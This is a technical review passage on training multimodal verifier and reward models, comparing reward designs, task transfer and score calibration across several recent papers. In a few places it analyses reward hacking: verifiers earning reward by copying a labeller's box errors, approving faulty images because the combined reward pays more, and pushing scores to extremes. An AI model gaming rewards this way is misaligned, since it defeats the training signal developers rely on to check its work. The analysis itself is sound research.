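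Let *F* again be the format reward, and let *V* be 1 for a right verdict and *M* be 1 for a right reason. In this comparison, the reward was

$$R = F + V \ \text{ (image matches)}, \qquad R = F + V \cdot M \ \text{ (image is faulty)}$$

The team trained two models for 80 steps with each kind of reason. Before this training, OmniVerifier-7B scored 0.650 on ViVerBench and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.654.

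| Starting model | Form of the reason | ViVerBench accuracy | Minutes per training step | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier-7B | box | 0.661 | 8.13 | 384 |
| OmniVerifier-7B | written explanation | 0.662 | 10.27 | 340 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | box | 0.671 | 8.74 | 516 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | written explanation | 0.670 | 11.08 | 488 |

Boxes and written explanations give practically equal accuracy, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that boxes "beat" explanations. The measured advantage of boxes is faster training. The rule computes each reward almost a thousand times as fast as the language model, but this shortens a training step by only about 21%, because the training system spends most of its time on other work. Boxes don't make the finished verifier faster to use, since the responses are slightly longer. Having the verifier mark a single point inside the faulty region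 instead gave the same accuracy.

The team also claims that boxes inherently prevent reward hacking, but didn't test this. The claim is partly plausible, because a confidently worded explanation might fool a language model but can't change the overlap between two boxes. But the models trained on written explanations did just as well on the benchmark, so they showed no visible hacking, at least within 80 steps. Requiring a box also doesn't make the verdict harder to guess. Where GPT-5 drew the box treated as correct, a verifier can earn reward by reproducing GPT-5's mistakes.

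### Why one combined reward teaches the reason poorly

In the formula above, *M* counts only when *V* is 1. If the verifier calls the repainted beach photograph "true", it earns nothing for its verdict and learns nothing about where the fault was. Let *p* be the probability that the verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues prove that the average training signal for the reason shrinks to *p* times its size under a separate reward. The signal also becomes noisier relative to its size. If *S* is the signal-to-noise ratio under a separate reward (the squared size of the average update divided by its variance), the combined reward lowers it to

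$$\frac{pS}{1 + (1-p)S}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *S* = 1, the ratio drops to 0.43. The proof treats a right verdict and a good reason as independent. This is only an approximation, because an attempt that notices that the kite is missing is more likely to answer "false".

The paper warns that the reason gets almost no training signal when *p* is close to zero. Guessing alone gives an average *p* of about 0.5 on a balanced dataset, so the signal would usually be stronger than that. But only the faulty images come with a reason for the verifier to learn, and *p* can be very low on those if the verifier starts out answering "true" to nearly everything.

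The combined reward can even encourage that habit. Suppose the verifier assigns probability *f* to an image being faulty, and its boxes pass with probability *q*. Apart from the format reward, answering "true" earns 1 − *f* on average, while answering "false" earns *f* × *q*. Before this training, OmniVerifier-7B located 29% of the faults in a test on synthetic images. With *q* at 0.29, "false" earns more only if *f* is above 0.78, so a verifier that puts the chance of a missing kite at 70% would earn more by approving the picture.

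OmniVerifier-M1's training avoids both problems by separating the two objectives. Every example appears once with a reward for the verdict alone, and each faulty example appears again with a reward for the box alone. In this table, "combined" is the single reward and "separate" is the new method.

| Test | OmniVerifier-7B: before | Combined | Separate | Qwen3-VL-8B: before | Combined | Separate |
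|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViVerBench, all tasks | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.680 |
| Checking counts | 0.527 | 0.640 | 0.710 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.565 |
| Physics in a still image | 0.525 | 0.487 | 0.467 | 0.604 | 0.595 | 0.583 |
| Robot stacking blocks | 0.728 | 0.601 | 0.589 | 0.671 | 0.639 | 0.652 |
| Locating faults, synthetic images | 0.290 | 0.545 | 0.710 | 0.375 | 0.665 | 0.780 |
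| Locating faults, real images | 0.265 | 0.495 | 0.670 | 0.325 | 0.605 | 0.725 |

Separate rewards made the verifiers much better at locating faults but added less than one percentage point to overall verdict accuracy. That is about the sampling error of a single score on a benchmark with 3,594 questions, but the gain is probably real because it appeared with both starting models and at two batch sizes.

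Accuracy fell on the physics and block-stacking questions. A box works well for reporting a missing kite but poorly for reporting that a robot placed its blocks in the wrong order. The training data also had no faults of that kind, so the models may have lost some skill at tasks they were no longer trained on.

The published comparisons include no model trained for the same 80 steps on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the starting models comes from rewarding reasons. This matters most for Qwen3-VL-8B, which had not been through OmniVerifier's training.

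### UnifiedReward-Think: reasoning in training and in use

Testing the effect of reasoning directly requires training the same verifier with and without it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) come closer to this in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They trained UnifiedReward, which writes direct answers or short rationales, to reason at length before choosing between two outputs, and called the result UnifiedReward-Think.

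Training had three stages. The team first had GPT-4o reason about pairs of generated images, kept the cases in which it chose correctly, and trained the verifier to imitate about 5,000 of them. This "cold start" teaches the format of the reasoning. The verifier then reasoned about a much larger set of pairs, covering generated images and video as well as answers about both. The team trained it on the responses that ended in a correct choice, a method called rejection sampling. The final stage used GRPO on the pairs the verifier got wrong, with eight attempts per pair and a reward of 1 for the format plus 1 for the correct choice.

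The cold start used only still images, but the format carried over to video. Wang and colleagues suggest this works because a video is a series of images, and the model has already learned something about how scenes change over time.

A verifier can guess a choice between two outputs as easily as a true/false verdict. To tie the choice to the reasoning, the verifier has to score both outputs on several dimensions and add up the scores. The team argues that a correct choice therefore implies sound reasoning. The scoring prevents a choice that contradicts the written scores, but the verifier can still choose a winner first and write scores to fit, as described earlier.

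The next table gives accuracy in percent, excluding ties for the generation tests. The "Answers about images" results are from VLRewardBench, and the two video columns are from GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench.

| Version | Answers about images | Generated images | Generated video (GenAI) | Generated video (VideoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 67.5 | 70.9 | 77.2 | 79.3 |
| UnifiedReward with GRPO, no reasoning | 69.0 | 71.3 | 78.4 | 79.5 |
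| After cold start | 66.9 | 68.6 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| After rejection sampling | 72.1 | 72.0 | 78.9 | 79.7 |
| After GRPO, with reasoning | 73.8 | 72.5 | 82.3 | 80.5 |
| Same final model, direct answers | 73.1 | 71.9 | 81.6 | 79.9 |

Learning to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning (the cold start) made the verifier less accurate on every test. Its accuracy improved when it trained next on its own successful reasoning (rejection sampling) and then on its failures. The final model beats the version trained without reasoning by 4.8 points on answers about images, 3.9 on one video test, and about one point on the other two tests. Some of this difference may come from extra training, because the version without reasoning skipped the cold start and rejection sampling.

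Most of the gain on answers about images comes from pairs that test for invented content, where accuracy rose from 58.1% to 72.7%. On pairs that test reasoning, it rose only from 65.1% to 66.0%. This makes sense if writing at length helps mainly by making the verifier check each claim against the picture.

The last row of the table is the most useful one for developers. After training, the verifier loses only 0.6 or 0.7 points when it skips the reasoning and answers directly, so it keeps nearly all the benefit without writing out the reasoning each time. This can save a lot of time, since even a brief rationale roughly tripled the original UnifiedReward's response time, and reasoning across several dimensions is longer. A developer who ranks images by comparing every pair would otherwise have that delay in each comparison.

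When ties count, the final model answering directly is less accurate than the original UnifiedReward on GenAI-Bench's video pairs (57.8% versus 60.7%). The new training pairs contained no ties, so they gave the verifier no practice at declaring one.

Omni-Reward also has a reasoning version, Omni-RewardModel-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning to write a critique before choosing between two outputs. They trained it on about 10,000 pairs, or 3% of the data, but trained the discriminative version on all of it. The two versions also start from different base models, so a difference in their accuracy could come from the reasoning, the amount of data or the base model.

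### Deciding what to check first

Long reasoning can still overlook what matters in a particular picture, so UnifiedReward-Flex, described earlier, adapts its criteria to each prompt and output. The Thinking Reward Model from Bai and colleagues first sets its criteria by writing a list of yes/no questions. It then answers each one, summarizes the answers by dimension, and gives a score.

Two of the three dimensions, fit to the prompt and visual quality, apply to every picture. The third is aesthetics for a new image and consistency with the source for an edited one. For the publisher's picture, the model's list of questions might cover whether the coat is red, whether the girl has let go of the kite, and whether her hand looks natural. If the publisher used an editing model to turn the kite yellow, the list would also cover whether the coat and the beach had stayed the same.

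The questions depend on the picture as well as the prompt, so the model can add a question about a strange-looking hand if the picture contains one. But two pictures made from the same prompt may get different questions, so their scores can measure slightly different things.

The developers used both reinforcement learning and examples from a teacher model to train the verifier to reason. The teacher wrote questions for about 20,000 generated images and 28,000 edits, and reviewers checked that the questions were complete, distinct and verifiable. The teacher then answered the approved questions and gave scores, which experts corrected. The developers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this data to write questions, to score using supplied questions, and to do both together.

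Next, the team used about 4,000 pairs of outputs to teach the model finer distinctions. It paired outputs for the same task and ranked each pair by the newly trained model's own scores, treating a small gap as a sign that the comparison was hard. If these rankings also determined which output counted as better, as the description suggests, this stage strengthened the model's existing preferences without adding new human judgments.

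Their first attempt at this stage used a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model, and it pushed the scores to extremes. The reward keeps growing as the gap between two scores widens, even when the order is already right. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model can therefore earn more by giving the better picture a 1 and the other a 0, although the publisher might happily print either. The replacement stops paying once the gap is wide enough. The model scores each picture eight times without seeing the other, and a score for the better picture earns 1 if it exceeds the other picture's average by more than a margin *m*:

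$$r = 1 \ \text{ if } \ s - \mu_{\text{other}} > m, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

A score for the better picture earns the reward if it exceeds the worse picture's average score by a set margin, which is 0.05 for generated images and zero for edits. For example, if the worse of two generated images averages 0.62, a score of 0.72 for the better one earns the reward and a score of 0.66 does not. A score of 0.95 earns the same reward as 0.72. The rule is reversed for the worse picture, whose score must fall below the better picture's average by the same margin.

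On the image-generation pairs of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the untrained Qwen3.5-9B was 59.4% accurate when it scored pictures one at a time. Training on the questions and scores raised this to 65.8%, and training on the pairs then raised it to 67.9%. These figures leave out pairs in which the model gave both pictures the same score. The untrained model reached 64.5% under a different test procedure, and the full training gained only 3.4 points over that result. On the benchmark's editing pairs, the finished model scored 58.2%, below the 67.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a larger untrained model.

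These results support the training as a whole but don't isolate the effect of writing the questions first. Isolating it would require a comparison with a second Qwen3.5-9B trained on the same scores without the questions, but the main comparisons are with the untrained model and other developers' systems.

The Thinking Reward Model is more clearly useful as a reward for training. Bai and colleagues used it to train an image editor, SenseNova-U1.5, and repeated the training with EditScore-72B, a specialist verifier eight times as large. The editor's score on the ImgEdit benchmark rose from 4.30 to 4.52 with the Thinking Reward Model and to 4.51 with EditScore-72B. After 300 steps, the spread of rewards within each group of edits had shrunk by 14.9% with the Thinking Reward Model and by 50.5% with EditScore-72B. GRPO relies on reward differences within a group, so the smaller verifier still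 provided more training signal at that point.

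## Whether learning to judge one task helps with another

Most of the verifiers described so far were trained on several judging tasks at once, and their developers believe that the tasks help each other. If they're right, a single verifier could be more accurate than separate ones as well as more convenient. But a verifier trained on a mixture of tasks can improve even if the tasks don't help each other, because the mixture contains more data.

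Suppose the publisher has 20,000 judged pictures and 20,000 judged captions. It trains one verifier on the pictures and another on both sets, and the second judges pictures better. This may be because the second verifier trained for longer, since twice the data meant twice as many weight updates. The publisher can check this by training the picture-only verifier on its pictures twice.

The mixed verifier also saw more distinct examples, which could explain its advantage. New examples usually teach a model more than repeats do, and they leave it less chance to memorize particular answers. To rule out this explanation, a comparison has to hold the number of distinct examples constant, for instance by testing 20,000 pictures against 10,000 pictures plus 10,000 captions. If the mixture still does better on pictures, the captions taught the verifier something that transfers to pictures.

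A more direct test is to train on captions alone and evaluate on pictures. Any gain must then come from the captions, but the model may have learned only something shallow, such as how to compare two candidates and answer in the right format.

### UnifiedReward on one, two and four tasks

Wang and colleagues trained versions of UnifiedReward on one, two or all four task families. The table gives accuracy in percent, excluding tied pairs on the generation tests. "Same medium" adds the other task in that medium, and "same kind" adds the matching task in the other medium. For a verifier of answers about images, "same medium" adds judging generated images, and "same kind" adds judging answers about video.

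| Test | Starting model | Own task only | Plus same medium | Plus same kind | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images (VLRewardBench) | 29.6 | 47.4 | 50.4 | 52.7 | 66.1 |
| Answers about video (ShareGPTVideo) | 48.2 | 74.2 | 78.6 | 76.6 | 84.0 |
| Generated images (GenAI-Bench) | 53.2 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Generated video (GenAI-Bench) | 51.4 | 69.4 | 71.6 | 73.6 | 77.2 |
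| Generated video (VideoGen-RewardBench) | 50.2 | 62.4 | 64.9 | 70.7 | 79.3 |

Every added task raised accuracy on every test. The largest gain from a single addition was 8.3 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, when a verifier trained to judge generated video also learned to judge generated images. This fits the team's idea that a verifier that can judge a still image can also judge the frames of a clip.

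These comparisons don't separate transfer from the amount of training, because each extra task added at least 50,000 examples if the team used its full datasets. The results for answers about images are also hard to explain. Adding generated images gained 3.0 points and adding answers about video gained 5.3, but using all four tasks gained 18.7. Either generated video, the remaining task, contributed more than the other two combined, or the tasks reinforce each other in a way that doesn't appear when only two are used.

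The scores themselves may also be inconsistent. VLRewardBench has three categories (general questions, invented content and reasoning), so overall accuracy should be a weighted average of the three, with the same weights for every model. For the mix of image understanding and image generation, the category scores are 49.8, 52.6 and 58.1, and the overall score is 50.4, which is only possible if invented content has at most 21% of the weight. For the full model, the category scores are 60.6, 78.4 and 60.5, and the overall score of 66.1 requires a weight of about 31%. The unweighted average of the categories puts the mixtures in the same order, rising from 46.8 for one task to 66.5 for all four, so the direction of the result seems reliable, but differences of a few points on this test are less so.

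### Matching updates, then matching data

Longer training explains little of the improvement from the full mixture. Wang and colleagues trained a verifier on each task alone, repeating the examples until it had received as many updates as the full model. For image understanding, this meant using 50,000 examples almost five times as often. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 1.6 points across the four tasks, or 4% to 14% of the full mixture's gain.

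The team concludes that the rest comes from the tasks helping each other, but this control matches only the number of updates. The full model was trained on 236,000 different examples, while the image-understanding verifier was still trained on only 50,000. Another experiment in the same paper, which varied the size of the mixture, is a fairer test. Its smallest mixture has 10,000 examples of each task, or 40,000 in all, fewer than any single-task verifier had.

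| Test | Own task only | Own task, repeated | 10,000 of each task | 30,000 of each task | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 47.4 (50,000 examples) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Answers about video | 74.2 (51,000) | 75.5 | 73.0 | 77.1 | 84.0 |
| Generated images | 64.0 (68,700) | 65.0 | 62.1 | 66.9 | 70.9 |

The paper's strongest evidence for transfer comes from answers about images. On these, the verifier trained on the small mixture scores 10.7 points higher than the single-task verifier, with a fifth as many examples of that task and fewer examples overall. VLRewardBench has 1,250 pairs, so the sampling error of one score is about 1.4 points, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The amount of training is also an unlikely explanation, unless the team trained on the small mixture for many more passes.

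The evidence that learning to judge one task helps with another comes from only one test. The starting model scored 29.6% on it, far below chance, which means it tended to prefer the bad answers. Training on 50,000 judged answers raised the score to 47.4%, still slightly below chance. The other tasks may have helped partly by correcting the model's preference for bad answers, which a better starting model might not have.

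The small mixture shows no such advantage on the other two tests. It scores 1.2 points lower on answers about video, roughly the sampling error on 1,000 test pairs, and 1.9 points lower on generated images. The gaps may be this small, despite training on a fifth or a seventh of the examples, because the other tasks made up for the missing examples. The missing examples could also have added little, as happens when a model has already learned most of what a dataset can teach it. Testing a verifier trained only on 10,000 examples of one task would settle this, but the published comparisons don't include one.

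The table omits generated video because the paper's labels are ambiguous. In the test with repeated examples, the column headed "GenAI Video" contains the same figures that the main results give for VideoGen-RewardBench, a different benchmark. In the experiment on mixture size, the smallest mixture scores 71.5% under almost the same heading. That beats the single-task verifier by 2.1 points if the figure is from GenAI-Bench, or by 9.1 points if it is from VideoGen-RewardBench.

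### Training on one task and testing on the rest

Wang and colleagues also tested each single-task verifier on the three tasks it hadn't trained on. The last column uses the VideoGen-RewardBench figures.

| Trained only on | Answers about images | Answers about video | Generated images | Generated video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 29.6 | 48.2 | 53.2 | 50.2 |
| Answers about images | 47.4 | 61.5 | 61.8 | 52.5 |
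| Generated images | 41.0 | 55.8 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Answers about video | 40.2 | 74.2 | 57.5 | 57.8 |
| Generated video | 36.0 | 62.7 | 60.2 | 62.4 |

All twelve results on unfamiliar tasks are higher than the starting model's. The gains in points are hard to compare, because some tasks have more room for improvement than others. It is more useful to express each gain as a share of what training on the tested task itself achieves. If *a*₀ is the starting model's accuracy on task *j*, *a*ᵢ its accuracy after training on task *i*, and *a*ⱼ its accuracy after training on task *j* itself, the share is

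$$s_{i \to j} = \frac{a_i - a_0}{a_j - a_0}$$

Training on answers about images raises accuracy on generated images by 8.6 points, and training on generated images raises it by 10.8, so *s* is 80%. From answers about images to generated video, *s* is only 19%. On average, *s* is about 65% between tasks in the same medium, 54% between the same kind of task in different media, and 31% between tasks that share neither. A verifier that has learned to judge captions should therefore help more with the publisher's pictures than with its clips.

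These percentages probably overstate how much judging skill the tasks share. The starting model scored close to 50% on three of the tests, so it could hardly compare two candidates, and any of the four datasets would have taught it to do that. This basic ability would transfer to almost any judging task, but a verifier needs to learn it only once. The resulting gain therefore gives little evidence about whether a competent judge of captions becomes a better judge of clips by studying more captions.

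The team also trained UnifiedReward from Qwen2.5-VL. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 77.7% at judging answers about images, against 66.1% for the original version. The published results include no single-task versions trained from Qwen2.5-VL, so they don't show whether joint training still helps a model that starts with better judgment.

### When one task crowds out another

Only 10,000 of the 88,000 pairs in UnifiedReward's training data compare generated videos. Wang and colleagues expected training on other tasks to make up for this shortage, but their test with unequal amounts of data per task suggests that such help has limits. When they kept the generated-video data at 10,000 examples and increased the other three tasks from 10,000 to 30,000 each, accuracy on those tasks rose by three or four points, but accuracy on generated video fell from 71.5% to 69.8%. When they also increased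 the generated-video data to 30,000 examples, accuracy on generated video rose to 72.9%, and accuracy on the other tasks stayed nearly the same or rose by about a point.

The drop of 1.7 points is small and comes from single training runs, but an intermediate mixture with 20,000 examples of the other tasks scored 71.0%, so the decline was at least steady. It also has a plausible mechanism. A training update on task *A* changes the loss on task *B* by approximately

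$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, \nabla L_A \cdot \nabla L_B$$

where *η* is the size of the step and each gradient *∇L* is the direction in which changing the weights raises that task's loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning *A* also reduces the loss on *B*. If they point in opposing directions, learning *A* makes the verifier worse at *B*. Early in training, two judging tasks may both push the model towards comparing candidates carefully. Later on, the remaining errors are more specific to each task, and the directions can diverge.

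Updates on *B* itself can repair the damage, but their share of training depends on the mixture. Generated video made up a quarter of the examples when all four tasks had 10,000 each, and a tenth after the other three grew to 30,000 each. The verifier was trained on as many judged clips as before, but with three times as many updates for other tasks between one clip and the next. A publisher with few judged clips and many judged captions could therefore do better by using only some of the captions, or by repeating the clips, than by training on everything it has.

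### Omni-Reward: breadth without higher accuracy

Omni-Reward's results are less favourable to joint training. Jin and colleagues trained a separate version of their discriminative verifier on each of three datasets: text pairs (about 74,000), pairs of answers about images (161,000), and pairs of generated images and video (82,000). They compared these versions with one trained on all three datasets. The table gives accuracy in percent without ties.

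| Outputs judged | Starting model | Text only | Answers about images only | Generated images and video only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 74.04 | 85.25 | 85.79 | 59.84 | 85.79 |
| Answers about images | 66.05 | 67.20 | 73.72 | 55.35 | 72.79 |
| Generated images | 58.50 | 51.47 | 47.62 | 67.80 | 67.12 |
| Generated video | 61.16 | 49.79 | 54.94 | 73.61 | 72.75 |
| Answers about video | 71.58 | 76.84 | 77.89 | 59.74 | 79.47 |
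| Answers about audio | 69.76 | 74.55 | 74.25 | 63.47 | 75.45 |
| Generated audio | 54.80 | 58.08 | 63.64 | 58.84 | 66.41 |
| 3D objects | 54.92 | 56.06 | 57.95 | 77.27 | 77.65 |
| Edited images | 48.79 | 59.90 | 61.35 | 65.70 | 65.70 |

Training the verifier only on generated images and video lowered its accuracy on text from 74.04% to 59.84%, or from 61.39% to 52.28% when it could also declare a tie. After training only on text, the verifier did no better than chance on generated images and video.

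Some of this loss may come from the switch from written verdicts to separate scores. The value head starts untrained, and one trained only on pictures may never have learned to score text, even if the underlying language model can still distinguish good answers from bad ones. Comparing the trained versions with each other avoids this problem, but the verifier trained on generated images and video is still about 25 points worse at judging text than the one trained on text.

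Learning to judge one task helps a lot with others of the same kind. Training on answers about images, with no text-only pairs, gave the same accuracy on text as training on the full data. It also raised accuracy on answers about video and audio, which were not in any of the training sets. Training on generated images and video raised accuracy on 3D objects, which the verifier receives as images, by 22 points.

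The version trained on all the data scores within one point of the best partial version on each of the first four tasks, which are the only ones in its training data. It had two to four times as many examples and updates but judged those tasks no better. Jin and colleagues report that mixed data "leads to significantly better generalization across tasks", and the average does rise, from 66.35% for the best partial version to 73.68%. Most of this rise comes from the full version being good at both kinds of task, while each partial version is good at one and close to guessing on much of the other.

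For the five tasks outside the training data, the full version beats the best partial one by 2.8 points on generated audio, 1.6 on answers about video and less than one on each of the others. The benchmark has only 411 pairs of generated audio, which gives each score a sampling error of about 2.5 points, so even the largest of these gains could be due to chance.

Jin and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence, which is how closely accuracy on different tasks correlates across the models they tested. The coefficients are 0.8 to 0.9 between understanding tasks and mostly 0.7 to 0.8 among image, video and 3D generation. They take this as a sign that tasks within each group share patterns. But a large, capable model tends to do well on everything, which would produce high correlations even if training on one task didn't help with another.

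Joint training raised accuracy on the verifier's own tasks for UnifiedReward but not for Omni-Reward. Omni-Reward started from a stronger judge and had more data for most of its tasks, so other tasks may have had less to add. The two verifiers also give their verdicts differently. UnifiedReward generates almost the same sentence for every task, using what its starting model had already learned about words, while Omni-Reward's value head has to learn from examples alone how to score a story and a picture on one numerical scale. Training both kinds of verifier on the same data from the same starting model would show which of these differences matters.

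### Which visual checks go together

Tasks within a single medium can require very different kinds of checking. Before training the final OmniVerifier, Zhang and colleagues trained four separate verifiers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, each on one kind of true/false question about still images: whether the right objects are present, whether their attributes are right, whether their positions are right, and whether a path through a maze is valid. They trained each verifier for 100 steps and tested all four on the 16 tasks of ViVerBench.

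The verifier trained on objects also improved at checking attributes, positions, bounding boxes, charts, LaTeX formulas and screenshots of user interfaces. Training on attributes had similar effects. Training on positions helped with objects and attributes, and it helped more than object training did with counting and other relations between objects. None of these three verifiers made reliable gains on mazes or robots stacking blocks, and training on mazes helped with almost nothing else.

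From this pattern, the team derived three "atomic capabilities":

- **Explicit alignment** is matching elements of the text directly to elements of the image, as in "Is there a blue kite?"
- **Relational verification** is checking how elements relate to each other, with some light reasoning, as in "Is the kite above the girl?"
- **Integrative reasoning** is combining the whole image with rules or several steps of inference, as in "Does this line lead out of the maze without crossing a wall?"

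Zhang and colleagues recommend one shared dataset for explicit alignment and relational verification, and a separate dataset for each task that needs integrative reasoning. If the publisher's book included a maze, a verifier trained on kites and coats would also need training on judged examples of mazes to check it.

The first half of that advice has better evidence than the second. Three training sets produced overlapping gains on tasks that look quite different, such as formulas and bounding boxes. The evidence against transfer from integrative reasoning comes only from mazes, which are unusual images. The team points out that they consist of blank space and plain black lines, unlike the rich textures of a photograph. The verifier may have failed to transfer because either the reasoning or the type of image is specific to mazes. Training on a reasoning task that uses photographs, such as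 judging whether a stack of objects would fall over, would help distinguish these explanations.

OmniVerifier's final training set contains only objects, attributes and relations, so its scores on other tasks further test the recommendation. Accuracy rose from the starting model's 74.2% to 91.2% on LaTeX formulas, from 67.3% to 80.2% on bounding boxes, and from 47.1% to 61.8% on physics in motion. It fell slightly on charts (from 55.6% to 54.8%) and on physics in a still image (from 52.9% to 51.7%), although the object-only verifier had improved on both. Accuracy on mazes rose from 52.7% to 56.3%, which is still close to guessing, while people score 99.7%. The three categories give a reasonable first guess about what will transfer, but they don't reliably predict the result on each task.

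### Charts, tables and vector graphics

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-ERM*, studied three narrower tasks, in which a model writes code to reproduce a chart, a table or a vector graphic. A program renders the code, and the verifier, also called Visual-ERM, compares the resulting image with the original. It lists every discrepancy it finds, with its type, location and severity. For example, if the original chart has five bars and the reproduction has four, the verifier should list the missing bar.

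The team trained the verifier from Qwen3-VL-8B on 104,000 comparisons of charts, 125,000 of tables and 111,000 of vector graphics, with labels from GPT-5-mini. The team also trained a separate version on each set alone. The scores below are strict F1 scores, which combine the share of reported discrepancies that are real with the share of real discrepancies that are reported.

| Trained on | Charts | Tables | Vector graphics |
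|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 3.3 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Charts only | 40.1 | 17.2 | 11.3 |
| Tables only | 17.1 | 53.6 | 14.1 |
| Vector graphics only | 16.4 | 11.4 | 26.4 |
| All three | 39.9 | 56.4 | 28.3 |

All three tasks require the same kind of output and much the same procedure, but performance on each depends mostly on training with that task's own data. Training on a different task achieves between 9% (vector graphics to tables) and 39% (tables to vector graphics) of what the task's own data achieves. Some of this transfer must come from learning to write a list of discrepancies at all, since the starting model scored almost nothing.

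Liu and colleagues conclude that the mixture shows positive transfer and no obvious harm. The F1 scores support the claim of no obvious harm, but the transfer is uncertain. The full version had about three times as many examples and updates as each single-task version and gained only 2.8 points on tables, 1.9 on vector graphics and nothing on charts. The extra training could account for all of these gains. The severity ratings also show one sign of interference. For tables, their correlation with the correct ratings fell from 0.21 in the starting model to 0.11 after training on charts alone, perhaps because a fault that is minor in a chart, such as a slightly shifted label, can change the meaning of a table.

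A small gain in a verifier's accuracy matters more if the models trained with that verifier also improve. Liu and colleagues used two of their verifiers as rewards for training a model to transcribe tables. The model's average score on the table benchmarks rose from 76.8 to 78.6 with the verifier trained only on tables, and to 79.5 with the one trained on all three tasks. On one of the benchmarks, olmOCRBench, the model scored higher with the table-only verifier (79.4 versus 78.1).

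Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison for image generation. They used verifiers to choose preference pairs for training the image generator SDXL, then scored its pictures with PickScore. The generator scored 57.82 before this training, 66.12 after training with a verifier trained only on generated images, and 68.28 after training with UnifiedReward. The two verifiers had matched training budgets, but again not the same number of distinct examples. In both studies, the single-task verifier produced most of the gain (about two-thirds for tables and four-fifths for images), and adding other tasks produced the rest.

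### Learning to judge from text first

There are far more human judgments of text than of images or video. MSRL, a training method from a different team, also Wang and colleagues, therefore teaches the model to reason about preferences from text alone before training it on images and video.

In the first stage, after a short imitation phase to teach the format of the reasoning, the team trained the model on 400,000 text examples. It froze the parts of the model that process images, so only the language component could change. In the second stage, the team replaced images and videos with captions. For the publisher's two beach pictures, the model would read two descriptions, one with a red coat and one with an orange coat, and decide which fits the request. The reward was 0.2 higher if the model first named the right kind of task, such as image generation. The team also mixed in some of the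 earlier text examples so the model would not forget what it had learned from them.

Captions leave things out, so a model that judges well from captions may still judge poorly from the images themselves. The team had the caption-trained model reason through each example several times, kept the attempts that agreed with the majority verdict, and chose the one in which the model was most confident. They then trained the model to produce both the caption and that reasoning from the image. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on the limited supply of judged images and videos.

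The method raised accuracy from 66.6% to 75.9% on VLRewardBench and from 70.2% to 75.7% on GenAI-Bench, without any new human judgments of images or video. Wang and colleagues tested models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gained more from the text stage. The accuracy gains reflect the whole training sequence, which also includes much extra training and the step that teaches the model to write captions. They show that plentiful text data can be a useful foundation for a visual verifier, but not how much of the improvement comes from judging skill carried over from text.

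This result is compatible with Omni-Reward, where text training left the verifier judging generated images at about chance level, because MSRL ends with training on the visual tasks themselves. Text training can teach a verifier to list the requirements and check each one, but the verifier still has to see whether the kite is blue. MSRL also has the verifier write its verdicts as text at every stage, so the later stages build on the same form of output that the text stage trained.

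### When to expect transfer

Across these experiments, the best predictor of transfer is whether two tasks require the verifier to detect the same kind of fault. Detecting an invented dog in a caption and detecting a missing kite in a picture both require comparing a list of objects with an image, and OmniVerifier's single-task runs and UnifiedReward's transfer results both suggest that training on one should help with the other. Detecting a kite that sinks when it should rise requires comparing one frame with the next, which a verifier can't learn from still images. Whether the tasks share a medium is a weaker predictor, since training on answers about images helped Omni-Reward judge text and audio answers but not generated images.

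Transfer should also be larger when the verifier starts out as a poor judge or has few examples of the task. Training on other tasks can then teach it basics such as reading both candidates before choosing. UnifiedReward started with such a model. Newer models are better judges even before they are trained as verifiers, so repeating the experiment today would probably produce smaller gains. For a task with its own rules, such as the maze, even a weak verifier will need examples of that task.

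Developers can test whether learning to judge one task helps with another by running a small experiment. For example, before adding 50,000 judged captions to its training data, a publisher could train one judge on a small mixture of tasks and another on an equally large set of pictures alone, then compare them on pictures neither has seen. It should score pictures, clips and captions separately, because the average can rise even if the judge gets worse at the task with the fewest examples.

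## Whether scores mean the same thing across tasks

The argument for one verifier also assumes that scores mean the same thing across tasks. Being able to pick the better of two outputs from the same task doesn't guarantee this. A verifier could rank every pair of pictures and every pair of video clips correctly, yet give a mediocre picture a 4 and an excellent clip a 3.

### Ranking, comparability and calibration

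Three properties of a verifier's scores are easy to confuse:

- **Ranking accuracy** is how often the verifier gives the higher score to the better of two outputs for the same prompt.
- **Comparability** means that equal scores stand for equal quality on different prompts.
- **Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that prove correct. Of 100 verdicts given with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right.

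A verifier can have one of these properties without the others. If it scored every clip two points too low, it would still rank clips perfectly, but a single pass mark for all tasks would reject some good clips. If it were 75% confident in every verdict and right 75% of the time, it would be calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help identify the wrong verdicts.

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) had three vision-language models score answers to questions about images. The models scored 5,717 answers from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores had the highest correlation with human scores (0.46). It put more than 99% of its probability on a single score in 83% of cases, but its scores matched the human ones only 32% of the time. Part of the mismatch may come from the human scores, since only one person rated each answer. The correlation was also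 calculated across answers to different questions, so it depends on whether scores are comparable between questions as well as on how well the model ranks answers to the same question.

### Why preference training doesn't set a common scale

The Bradley-Terry loss, which Omni-Reward's discriminative model uses, depends only on the difference between two scores for the same input. Take any function *g* of the task input and the criterion, and add it to every score:

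$$r'(x, y, c) = r(x, y, c) + g(x, c)$$

Both outputs in a training pair share *x* and *c*, so *g* drops out of the difference:

$$r'(x, y_+, c) - r'(x, y_-, c) = r(x, y_+, c) - r(x, y_-, c)$$

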